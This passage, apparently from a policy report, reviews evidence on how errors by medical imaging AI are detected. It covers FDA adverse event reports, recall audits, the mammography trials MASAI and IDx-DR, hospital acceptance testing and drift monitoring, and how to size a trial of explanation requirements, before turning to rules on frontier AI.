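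Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report a suspected device-related death to both FDA and the manufacturer, but physicians' offices are exempt, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Hospitals must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to FDA if they don't know who made the device. The deadline is ten working days, according to the copy of the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*. Individual clinicians and patients may report but don't have to.

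Suppose BriefCase fails to flag a thin bleed, and the radiologist, who might have looked harder at a flagged scan, reports the scan as normal. Two days later the patient collapses and a second scan shows the blood. Before the case can appear in MAUDE as a problem with AI, someone has to notice the bleed on the first scan, find out that the software analysed that scan, suspect that the missing alert influenced the radiologist, and tell Aidoc. Aidoc then has to decide whether its product may have contributed to the injury.

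The process could easily stop at the first or second step. A radiologist signed the report, so the hospital may treat the case as an ordinary reading error, and the record contains no alert that would prompt anyone to ask about the software. Even a hospital that does ask may not consider the miss a malfunction, because Aidoc's own test found that BriefCase misses about 4% of bleeds, so occasional misses are expected.

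Babic and colleagues make a similar point about software that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, the fault would be obvious. But MAUDE collects reports about individual events, and a fault that shows only across many patients does not fit easily into such a report.

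Errors that clinicians catch seldom reach the MAUDE database either. When a radiologist dismisses a false alarm, nobody is hurt and the hospital has nothing it must report. MAUDE provides neither of the counts needed to calculate the error detection rate. FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is, because of under-reporting, unverified causes and missing information about how often devices are used.

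### The study of 691 devices

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) audited the public summaries of all 691 AI devices on FDA's list from September 1995 to July 2023, of which 531 were in radiology. In November 2024, they searched for adverse events and recalls involving these devices.

| Item in the public summary | Devices that reported it | Share of 691 |
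|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Number of study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Bias assessment | 60 | 8.7% |
| Potential risks to health | 42 | 6.1% |
| Demographic make-up of the study population | 31 | 4.5% |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 | 0.4% |

Sixty devices had a bias assessment, meaning separate results for different groups of patients. Of these, 49 had results by sex and 37 by age, but only 17 by race or ethnicity. Where companies reported a sample size, the median was 300. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial.

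Reported bias assessments rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones, while safety assessments fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Like other audits of summaries, this one may have missed assessments that were in the applications FDA reviewed.

Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), which concerned just 36 of the 691 devices (5.2%). Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices 113 times, according to the paper's results section, though its discussion section gives 111 recalls of 39 devices. Under FDA's definition, a recall can be a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the product on the market. Devices with adverse event reports were much more likely to have been recalled (14 of 36, against 26 of the 655 without reports).

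These counts are weak evidence about whether AI misleads clinicians, because they include recalls for faults in any part of a machine. Reasons for recall include grease that could leave false marks on head scans, noise that could damage a patient's hearing, and a probe handle that might crack. One device had 27 recalls, nearly a quarter of the total, and the examples given for it involve radiation doses and how patients are positioned for treatment.

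Lin and colleagues attribute 75% of the recalls to software, but that category includes slow start-up and scans sent to the wrong patient. Only one of the examples they list for the 40 devices clearly describes software that failed to find disease. That product's low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment.

AI devices had fewer adverse events and recalls than other devices cleared through the 510(k) route, such as surgical devices and implants. Lin and colleagues rightly do not find this reassuring. A broken implant is hard to overlook, but a missed nodule may be discovered a year later, if at all, and look like the radiologist's mistake.

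### Few reports concern software that reads images

Babic and colleagues examined 943 MAUDE reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Almost two-thirds concerned two non-imaging products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275). They write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their table doesn't support that figure, since the four most-reported product codes account for 82%.

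Judging by the product codes, about 18% of the reports concerned scanners or software that works on medical images. Most of these (101 reports) were about HeartFlow's analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries. Triage software made up most of the image-reading products in the audits described earlier, but its two product codes had only two reports between them. Both were under QAS, one of a malfunction and one of an injury, and there were none under QFM. Either these products almost never contribute to harm or the harm isn't being traced to them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the database.

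One HeartFlow report shows how hard it is to attribute an error even when someone reports it. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan then showed that the first result was a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. The report was filed in MAUDE as an injury, but HeartFlow's investigation attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software. MAUDE has no field for whether the analyst accepted a wrong output or made a correct one wrong, which is the important detail for a study of oversight.

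Many fields in the reports are empty. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, and the date from 32%. Babic and colleagues also report that 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, but their counts (610 of 943) give 65%. Completed entries can also be misleading. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and in neither did the reporter attribute the death to the device.

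### What the recalls were about

Two other analyses classify recalls in more detail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the cause the manufacturer gave. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries and records the types of problem reported for each device.

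| Analysis | Devices studied | Devices recalled | Share in imaging | Share involving wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 | Not given | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 | Not given | 109 of 182 recall events (60%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 | 30 of 43 recalled devices (70%), counting all of radiology | 10 of 43 recalled devices (23%) |

Manufacturers recalled 4.3% of radiology devices and 6.2% of other devices. Radiology accounted for 70% of the recalled devices, but it supplied 77% of all the devices, so its share of recalls doesn't suggest that radiology devices are especially dangerous.

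The two figures for wrong outputs differ mainly because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall with a device, so one product could be counted many times, and their category of "diagnostic or measurement errors" covers all medical specialties. Ren and colleagues checked whether any report or notice about a recalled device mentioned a problem with its output. Neither figure separates models that misread scans from other faults, such as a display that flipped the image left to right, so the share of recalls caused by a model misreading an image is unknown and could be well below 23%.

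Ren and colleagues also found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than for any other type of problem. This category covers cases where people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected, so it could include both a doctor who relied too heavily on an alert and a technician who chose the wrong scan setting. They write in the abstract that such problems "most often triggered recalls", but their data show only that the same devices had both usage problems and recalls.

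Both analyses link recalls to missing evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study, 7.2% of those with no information about one, and 2.6% of those with a study. After adjustment for other differences, however, the estimated effect of missing information was small and uncertain (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). The type of product mattered more, as manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software sold alone.

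Based on this evidence, a hospital could reasonably prefer a product with a published study. But this is a possible benefit of disclosing information about the device, and none of the recall analyses recorded whether a product explained its outputs.

### The stroke software letter

FDA's experience with stroke software shows what can happen to instructions once a product is in use. In February 2018 the agency authorised Viz.AI's ContaCT, the first product in the triage class. It analyses CT angiograms for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and sends an alert to a specialist's phone. In a test on 300 scans it detected 87.8% of blockages, missing about one in eight, according to FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces.

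FDA judged that these misses would add no risk, because radiologists would go on reading every scan as usual. It foresaw that doctors might use the alerts for diagnosis and relied on the special controls, including labelling, to prevent this. Users were warned that the product should not be "relied upon to make or confirm diagnosis". FDA included a similar warning in its public announcement.

Four years later, FDA wrote to health care providers about all software of this type in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). Information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know what the software was for, and the agency warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It reminded them that the software cannot rule out a blockage, even when it raises no alert, and that some products do not cover every artery in the brain.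 It advised providers who were unsure which arteries a product covered to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer.

In July 2023, FDA updated the letter to include a study it had funded, which tested two of these products at two US medical centres. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023) reports that both did about as well as their manufacturers had claimed in the largest arteries but worse in smaller branches. Alerts reached doctors' phones with little or no warning that they were for triage only, sometimes where no expert radiologist was available to interpret the scan immediately.

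Almost everything in the letter was already in the product information. A manufacturer could comply fully with the labelling rules, and a neurologist checking a phone at night could still take the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no blockage. FDA's original reasoning about missed blockages holds only if doctors behave as they would have without the software, and a warning in a manual is a weak way to ensure that.

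The letter doesn't show how common the misunderstanding was. FDA gave no number of users or injured patients and did not say how it learned of the problem. It is unlikely to have learned from a large number of adverse event reports, since Babic and colleagues found only two under ContaCT's product code. In the 2023 update, FDA left its recommendations unchanged and did not report whether doctors had begun to use the software differently.

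Explaining the alerts would not have helped with scans that produced no alert. A note on the phone screen listing the arteries the software does not assess would have addressed the problem more directly.

### Older mammography software in routine practice

Mammography offers better evidence about radiologists, because US registries link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. If a woman has a normal result and a doctor finds cancer within the year, the registry records a miss whether or not anyone complains. Researchers used these records to study computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998.

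*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, covering about 429,000 mammograms from 222,000 women. Seven of the facilities began using computer-aided detection software during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) studied about 626,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, roughly 496,000 of them with the software.

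| Study | Measure | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, the seven adopting facilities | Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| | Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| | Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In the first study, the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was statistically significant. That fall amounts to about 30 extra false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate also rose by about 20%. Radiologists at the seven facilities were new to the software, and some might have learned over time to ignore its poorer marks.

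Lehman and colleagues studied a later period, when radiologists were familiar with the software. By then, both the extra false alarms and any sign of a benefit had disappeared. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, sensitivity was lower with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). They may have searched unmarked areas less carefully, as the British screening readers in the experiment described earlier seem to have done. But the study was not randomised, so differences between the facilities or patients could also have contributed.

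The accuracy figures themselves should not be applied to current products. The older programs looked for features that engineers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks, and they marked many harmless spots. Neural networks trained on large collections of mammograms are considerably more accurate, so radiologists have more reason to take their marks seriously. That could make the marks more useful, but it could also lead radiologists to be too reassured when there is no mark.

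The gap between testing and practice is more relevant to current AI. Earlier reader studies had suggested that computer-aided detection would help radiologists find more cancers, and hospitals adopted it widely before the registry studies found no such gain. Explanations that help in a reader study could also fail to help in practice. But the older software marked suspicious areas without giving reasons, and the two registry studies tested only whether it helped overall. Neither compared different displays, so they don't show whether a better explanation would have changed the result.

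### Why the reports cannot settle the question

It would be tempting to compare adverse event reports for products with and without explanations. FDA advises against any such comparison in FDA's *total product life cycle tplc data sources and disclaimers*, which rules out using MAUDE to compare event rates between products. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = scans analysed × share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs accepted × share of those that cause reportable harm × share of that harm reported

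Explanations are meant to lower the third factor, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept. MAUDE records only the product of all the factors, so it can't show whether that share has fallen.

Suppose, for illustration, that two products each analyse a million scans and get 5% of them wrong, or 50,000 each. Clinicians accept 60% of the wrong outputs from the product without explanations and 30% from the product with them. If one accepted error in 1,000 causes a serious injury, the product without explanations contributes to 30 serious injuries and the other to 15.

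Now suppose that hospitals report 20% of the injuries involving the first product and 40% of those involving the second, because the second product's stored explanations make it easier to see afterwards that the software was wrong. Each product then has six reports, even though the second was involved in half as many injuries. If hospitals used the second product four times as much, it would have 24 reports and appear more dangerous than the first.

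Therefore, neither the number of reports nor a change in that number can show whether explanations help. A rise in reports after a manufacturer added explanations might mean that the explanations were misleading clinicians, that clinicians had become better at recognising the software's errors, or that sales had grown.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use their products, and check whether similar patients get similar outputs. Lin and colleagues want an agreed definition of an AI-related adverse event, standard categories such as missed diagnoses and unnecessary biopsies, and automatic links to health records. These changes would make it easier to find faulty products, but testing explanations would require more information in the records.

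| Field | Who could supply it | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and the output for the scan | The software, automatically | Connecting a missed diagnosis to the product, even where there was no alert |
| Whether an explanation was available, of what type, and whether the clinician opened it | The software, automatically | Comparing readings with and without explanations |
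| The clinician's reading before and after seeing the output | The reporting system | Showing whether the clinician accepted or rejected the output, and whether it changed their mind |
| The final diagnosis, with its date and source | The hospital | Establishing whether the output was wrong |
| Total scans analysed and flagged, by version and type of explanation | The manufacturer, each quarter | Turning counts into rates |

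The third field would be the hardest to collect, because radiologists would have to record a first impression before seeing the alert, and they often see the alert before they open the scan. The other fields mostly exist already in software logs, image archives and patient records, but different organisations control these sources.

Even complete reports would cover only cases in which somebody had noticed harm. To calculate an error detection rate, hospitals would also have to follow up a random sample of ordinary scans, including those on which the clinician and the software agreed, because errors that both made are the least likely to be reported. A hospital's own monitoring programme could do this for the products it uses. Hospitals that switch explanations on may also differ in staffing or patients from those that leave them off, so a fair comparison would need the same hospital to use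 the software with and without explanations.

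## Finding errors through trials and monitoring

Regulators and hospitals can measure how often imaging AI is wrong, without knowing why, by comparing its outputs with confirmed diagnoses before sale or during use. These comparisons have produced much stronger evidence about imaging AI than explanations have, but the best evidence is expensive to produce and few products have any. The same methods could also show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

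### What each method can find

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown with each result | An output based on the wrong part of the image, if the explanation is faithful and the reader notices | Disease the software did not flag | Readers' time on every scan |
| Standalone test on stored images | How often the software is wrong, overall and for each group of patients | How clinicians respond to wrong outputs | Collecting images with confirmed diagnoses |
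| Reader study | Whether clinicians do better with the software | Habits that form over months of routine use | Clinicians' time |
| Prospective trial | Errors that arise with real patients, staff and equipment | Rare errors, and faults in later versions | Often years of work and large numbers of patients |
| Acceptance test at one hospital | Poor performance on that hospital's scanners and patients | Anything that changes afterwards | Staff time |
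| Registry or drift monitoring | Changes after an update or a new scanner | Faults present from the start, unless someone checks diagnoses | Continuous data collection |

In a standalone test, the manufacturer runs the software on stored images without a clinician. This suits triage software. For detection and diagnosis software, FDA also requires evidence that readers perform better with the software. Autonomous software has no reader, but its accuracy still depends on the person who takes the images, and a test on stored images cannot measure that person's effect.

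Some in the field want fewer reader studies. In its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai calls them costly and argues that standalone tests can replace them because clinicians "routinely verify" the AI's recommendations. The American College of Radiology (2026) made a similar suggestion to FDA for software restricted to people qualified to read the images without it. Both arguments depend on qualified readers catching the software's mistakes, but in the experiments described earlier, clinicians accepted most wrong suggestions. Standalone tests can compare two products' accuracy well, but they can't detect automation bias.

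Manufacturers could calculate the error detection rate from the reader studies they already run, without recruiting more readers, because they know the correct diagnosis, the software's output and each reader's answer. If 20 radiologists each read the same 300 scans with the software, and it is wrong on 15 of them, the study contains 300 readings of wrong outputs, 20 for each of the 15 scans.

### IDx-DR, a product without a reader

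In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It analyses photographs of the retina and tells staff at a primary care clinic whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, so an explanation could not have served as a check on each result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the prospective trial that provided the main evidence.

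Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients and scans showing retinal thickness. Specialist readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

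The researchers could compare the software's results with the specialists' for 819 people. The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and correctly found no disease in 556 of the 621 who did not. With the statistical adjustments chosen in advance, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. One adjustment was needed because, partway through, the researchers had begun recruiting people with high blood sugar to get enough cases.

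FDA and the company had agreed on targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded both. Its estimates did, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below 85%. The formal test was easier to pass because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

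The researchers also accounted for missing results. Forty people had no usable grading from the specialists. When the researchers assumed that the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which was still high enough to pass. For another 33 people, the software reported that the photographs were too poor to use. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic would need to refer such patients to a specialist rather than assume they were healthy.

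An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop to a more demanding reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss about 3 in every 100 cases, but in the trial it missed about 13. Most of the missed cases were less urgent, since the software detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

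Even a good prospective trial measures performance against one standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a later Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needs referral was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was only about 62% to 64%. A clinic should therefore ask which definition of disease an accuracy figure uses.

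The company also accepts contractual liability for the software's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the company a financial reason to find errors even though no doctor checks each photograph.

### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest completed trial described here, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested AI that works alongside radiologists. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

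| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. The other figures come from the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

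Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference of roughly 11 cancers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this outcome, but not that it prevents interval cancers. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger because that difference was statistically significant.

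Such trials have to be large. According to Sánchez, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

These results hold whether or not anyone can explain why Transpara gives a mammogram a 9 rather than a 10. But the published outcomes don't show how often radiologists rejected the software's errors or separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of sending high-scoring mammograms to a second reader. The results may also transfer poorly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

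A second randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested AI as a way to choose patients for another scan. Researchers used AI to score mammograms that radiologists had read as normal, invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to take part, and randomly assigned them to an MRI scan or no MRI (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than one-fifth as common among those who had the MRI. Because everyone in the comparison had a high AI score, the trial shows the value of an MRI for women the AI selected, but not whether the AI chose better than another method would have.

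England is now running a larger trial than either, called EDITH. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. The cost is about £14 per woman, which is low for a trial and possible only because a national programme already screens these women and can follow them up.

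### Three devices out of 1,357

Few products have evidence like this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) started with every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name together with outcomes such as death or readmission. They also collected trial registration numbers from FDA's 510(k) summary pages and looked for publications from those trials.

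Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Of those 34, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of all the devices but only three of the 34 linked to a registered trial.

The census probably counts too few trials. MASAI is a registered trial of Transpara, which is FDA-authorised, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes. The census lists no trial conducted in a single country outside the US, so it appears to have left MASAI out, even though Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early MASAI paper in their introduction. A search that starts from registration numbers on FDA's pages will miss trials that researchers run after clearance or that the manufacturer did not mention to FDA.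 Adding MASAI would not change the overall findings much, and it might not count as a fourth outcome trial, because interval cancer is partly a measure of accuracy.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not see manufacturers' unpublished studies or open every summary in full, and that they did not compare AI with other devices, many of which also reach the market without outcome trials. Diab and Lotter's objection to audits of device summaries applies here too. Some devices probably don't need an outcome trial. A program that sharpens images or measures the width of an artery affects a patient's survival only indirectly, and a standalone test may be enough.

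The researchers propose three stages of evidence: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Two thousand is far too few for a screening trial. At the rates in MASAI, a trial of 2,000 women would find about three or four interval cancers in total, too few to compare two groups. It might be enough for software used on very ill patients, because deaths and complications are common among them.

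Hospitals can use the census in the meantime. One of the researchers told AuntMinnie that buyers should ask a vendor for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and should also ask whether the trial's patients resembled the hospital's own and whom the trial excluded.

### Acceptance tests and drift

Hospitals also have to test products themselves, because accuracy varies from place to place. RSNA reports that many practices find AI performs worse than expected on their own patients. In an acceptance test, a hospital runs the software on its own past scans before any radiologist relies on it. If the hospital tests 100 scans with confirmed brain bleeds, software with BriefCase's reported sensitivity of 96% should miss about four. The probability of such software missing 12 or more by chance is less than one in 1,000, so a hospital that found 12 misses could refuse the product or ask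 the manufacturer to find the cause.

The clearest measured example of this kind of test catching a fault comes from outside imaging. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may have sepsis, was deployed in more than half of US hospitals, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. When outside researchers compared its alerts with patients' diagnoses, they found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

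Software can change after it passes an acceptance test. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography product on screening data from Norway. The older version, 1.7, gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of 129 out of every 1,000 women with these cancers if the old version had been used, compared with 65 with the new one.

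For interval cancers, however, the two versions were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The update therefore helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding but not with those they had missed. MASAI used version 1.7, so even its final results, published three years after recruitment ended, apply to an older product. A hospital could repeat the Norwegian comparison on its own mammograms before accepting an update, which would also show if the new version was worse.

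Drift monitoring looks for changes between such tests. The simplest method is to count alerts. If a hospital scans 500 heads a week and BriefCase performs as Aidoc reported, about 94 scans should trigger an alert. A jump to 130 would be a clear sign that something had changed, perhaps a scanner setting. If sensitivity fell from 96% to 86%, missed bleeds would rise from about 3 a week to 10 or 11, but alerts would fall only from 94 to about 86, which is within normal variation. To detect this more dangerous fault, the hospital would have to compare the software's outputs with radiologists' reports.

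Registries make such comparisons easier by pooling results from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which lets a hospital compare its results with national benchmarks. It also runs ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises hospitals for using AI safely. The college warns that US providers receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, so small practices often have to trust the manufacturer. RSNA wants both radiologists and vendors to report problems directly to the FDA, and wants hospitals to keep access to old versions of AI software so they can find out what an update changed.

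### The petition to replace review with monitoring

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to rely more on this kind of monitoring and less on review before sale. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the petition covered triage, detection and diagnosis software, and software that combines detection with diagnosis. It would have let a company with a previous clearance sell new products of these types without another 510(k), although a triage clearance would have counted only towards other triage products.

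In return, the company would have had to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results and put the instructions inside the software. It could have sold the product only to sites that trained their staff to use it. The published conditions offered transparency through disclosure but did not include reasons for individual outputs. The American College of Radiology pointed out that exempt products would also have had no 510(k) summary, so the public would have lost its main source of information about them. It asked FDA to require a public model card and registry participation if the agency granted the petition.

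Harrison.ai says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, far less than in Europe, and that companies remove findings from their US products to get them through review. This is a real problem, because patients can suffer if software that would have spotted their cancer never reaches the hospital. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* notes that FDA does not systematically track the removal of findings.

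FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists what it generally considers before exempting a type of device:

- whether the type has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks;
- whether the features that make it safe and effective are well established;
- whether users would readily detect a harmful change before it caused harm, or the change would not materially increase the risk;
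- whether changes would be unlikely to move the product into another class.

FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. It rejected the claim that radiologists would see harmful changes for themselves, and argued that one clearance does not show that a company can develop a different product well. According to Carey, it cited every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code over several years. Reviewers had put all of these submissions on hold, each partly because of problems with performance testing or results, and many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. FDA also objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency considered the exemption against the public interest and beyond its legal power.

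Harrison.ai sees the same record of holds as a sign that FDA should reconsider its demands. The figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the company is right, because a hold might mean that the software performed badly or only that the company had described its test poorly. But in either case, reviewers wanted something corrected before experienced companies could sell their products. The petition would have removed that check while hospitals still lacked the money and systems to replace it. RSNA, which opposed the petition, called existing monitoring of AI after sale "underdeveloped".

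### Testing an explanation requirement

A regulator considering an explanation mandate could test it like any other safety measure, by comparing error detection rates in two equal groups of readings, one with explanations and one without.

The number of wrong outputs needed depends on the size of the improvement. If *p*₁ is the error detection rate without explanations and *p*₂ the rate with them, a standard approximation is:

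wrong outputs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 384 wrong outputs per group, and a slightly more exact version gives about 390. If the AI is wrong on 5% of scans, each group needs about 7,800 reads to include 390 wrong outputs.

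| Error detection rate with explanations (50% without) | Wrong outputs per group | Reads per group if 5% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,565 | about 31,300 |
| 60% | about 390 | about 7,800 |
| 70% | about 93 | about 1,860 |

These numbers apply only if every reading is independent. If each radiologist saw ten wrong outputs, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between that radiologist's readings would increase the required sample size by 45%.

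Before that adjustment, a trial aiming to detect a rise from 50% to 60% would need 15,600 reads in total, about a seventh of the number of women in MASAI. A department whose software analyses 60 scans a day would reach that total in 260 days. Finding out which outputs were wrong would be harder, because experts would have to re-read many of the scans.

The number of scans a study needs also depends on the type of error. With the earlier figures for BriefCase, 1,000 scans would produce 44 false alarms but only 6 missed bleeds. A study would need about 8,900 scans per group to measure the effect on false alarms alone, and 65,000 to measure the effect on missed bleeds. A smaller trial could therefore show that explanations help radiologists dismiss false alarms while providing almost no evidence about missed bleeds.

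A reader study could be much smaller because researchers can choose cases where the AI is wrong more often. If a quarter of the outputs were wrong, each group would need only 1,560 reads, though readers might become more suspicious than they would be at work. A third group could see a sham explanation, such as a coloured patch placed wherever the disease most often occurs. If the sham worked as well as the real explanation, the benefit would come from making readers look again, which a manufacturer could achieve more simply. Researchers could not ethically show sham explanations to radiologists treating real patients.

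### How explanation and testing can work together

Testing shows that a product fails but often not why, which the manufacturer needs to know to fix it. IDx-DR, for example, has separate detectors for the visible signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Abràmoff and colleagues found that it raised fewer false alarms in people over 65. They suggested that this was because the retina's inner surface is often shinier in younger people, and the software can mistake the reflection for fatty deposits. They would have had much less evidence about the cause if a single network had gone straight from photograph to diagnosis.

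Knowing how a model works can also help when a trial has too few patients. Only 12 of the 819 people in the IDx-DR analysis were Asian, and perhaps three had the disease, so the trial could not measure the software's sensitivity for them. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the signs of retinopathy are the same in every ethnic group, and that software built to look for those signs is less likely to be biased. That is a good reason to expect similar accuracy, but photographs can differ between groups even when the disease does not, so the software still needs to be tested on more Asian patients.

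## What the record implies for rules on frontier AI

Lawmakers are now regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two of the leading developers are the US companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Someone who wanted to apply the evidence on imaging AI to these models could argue as follows:

1. Rules on frontier AI rely on disclosure or explanation.
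2. In medical imaging, nobody has shown that disclosure or explanation leads people to catch more errors.
3. Frontier AI is like imaging AI in the respects that matter for oversight.
4. Therefore, rules on frontier AI need a further test, which is whether people catch more errors because of them.

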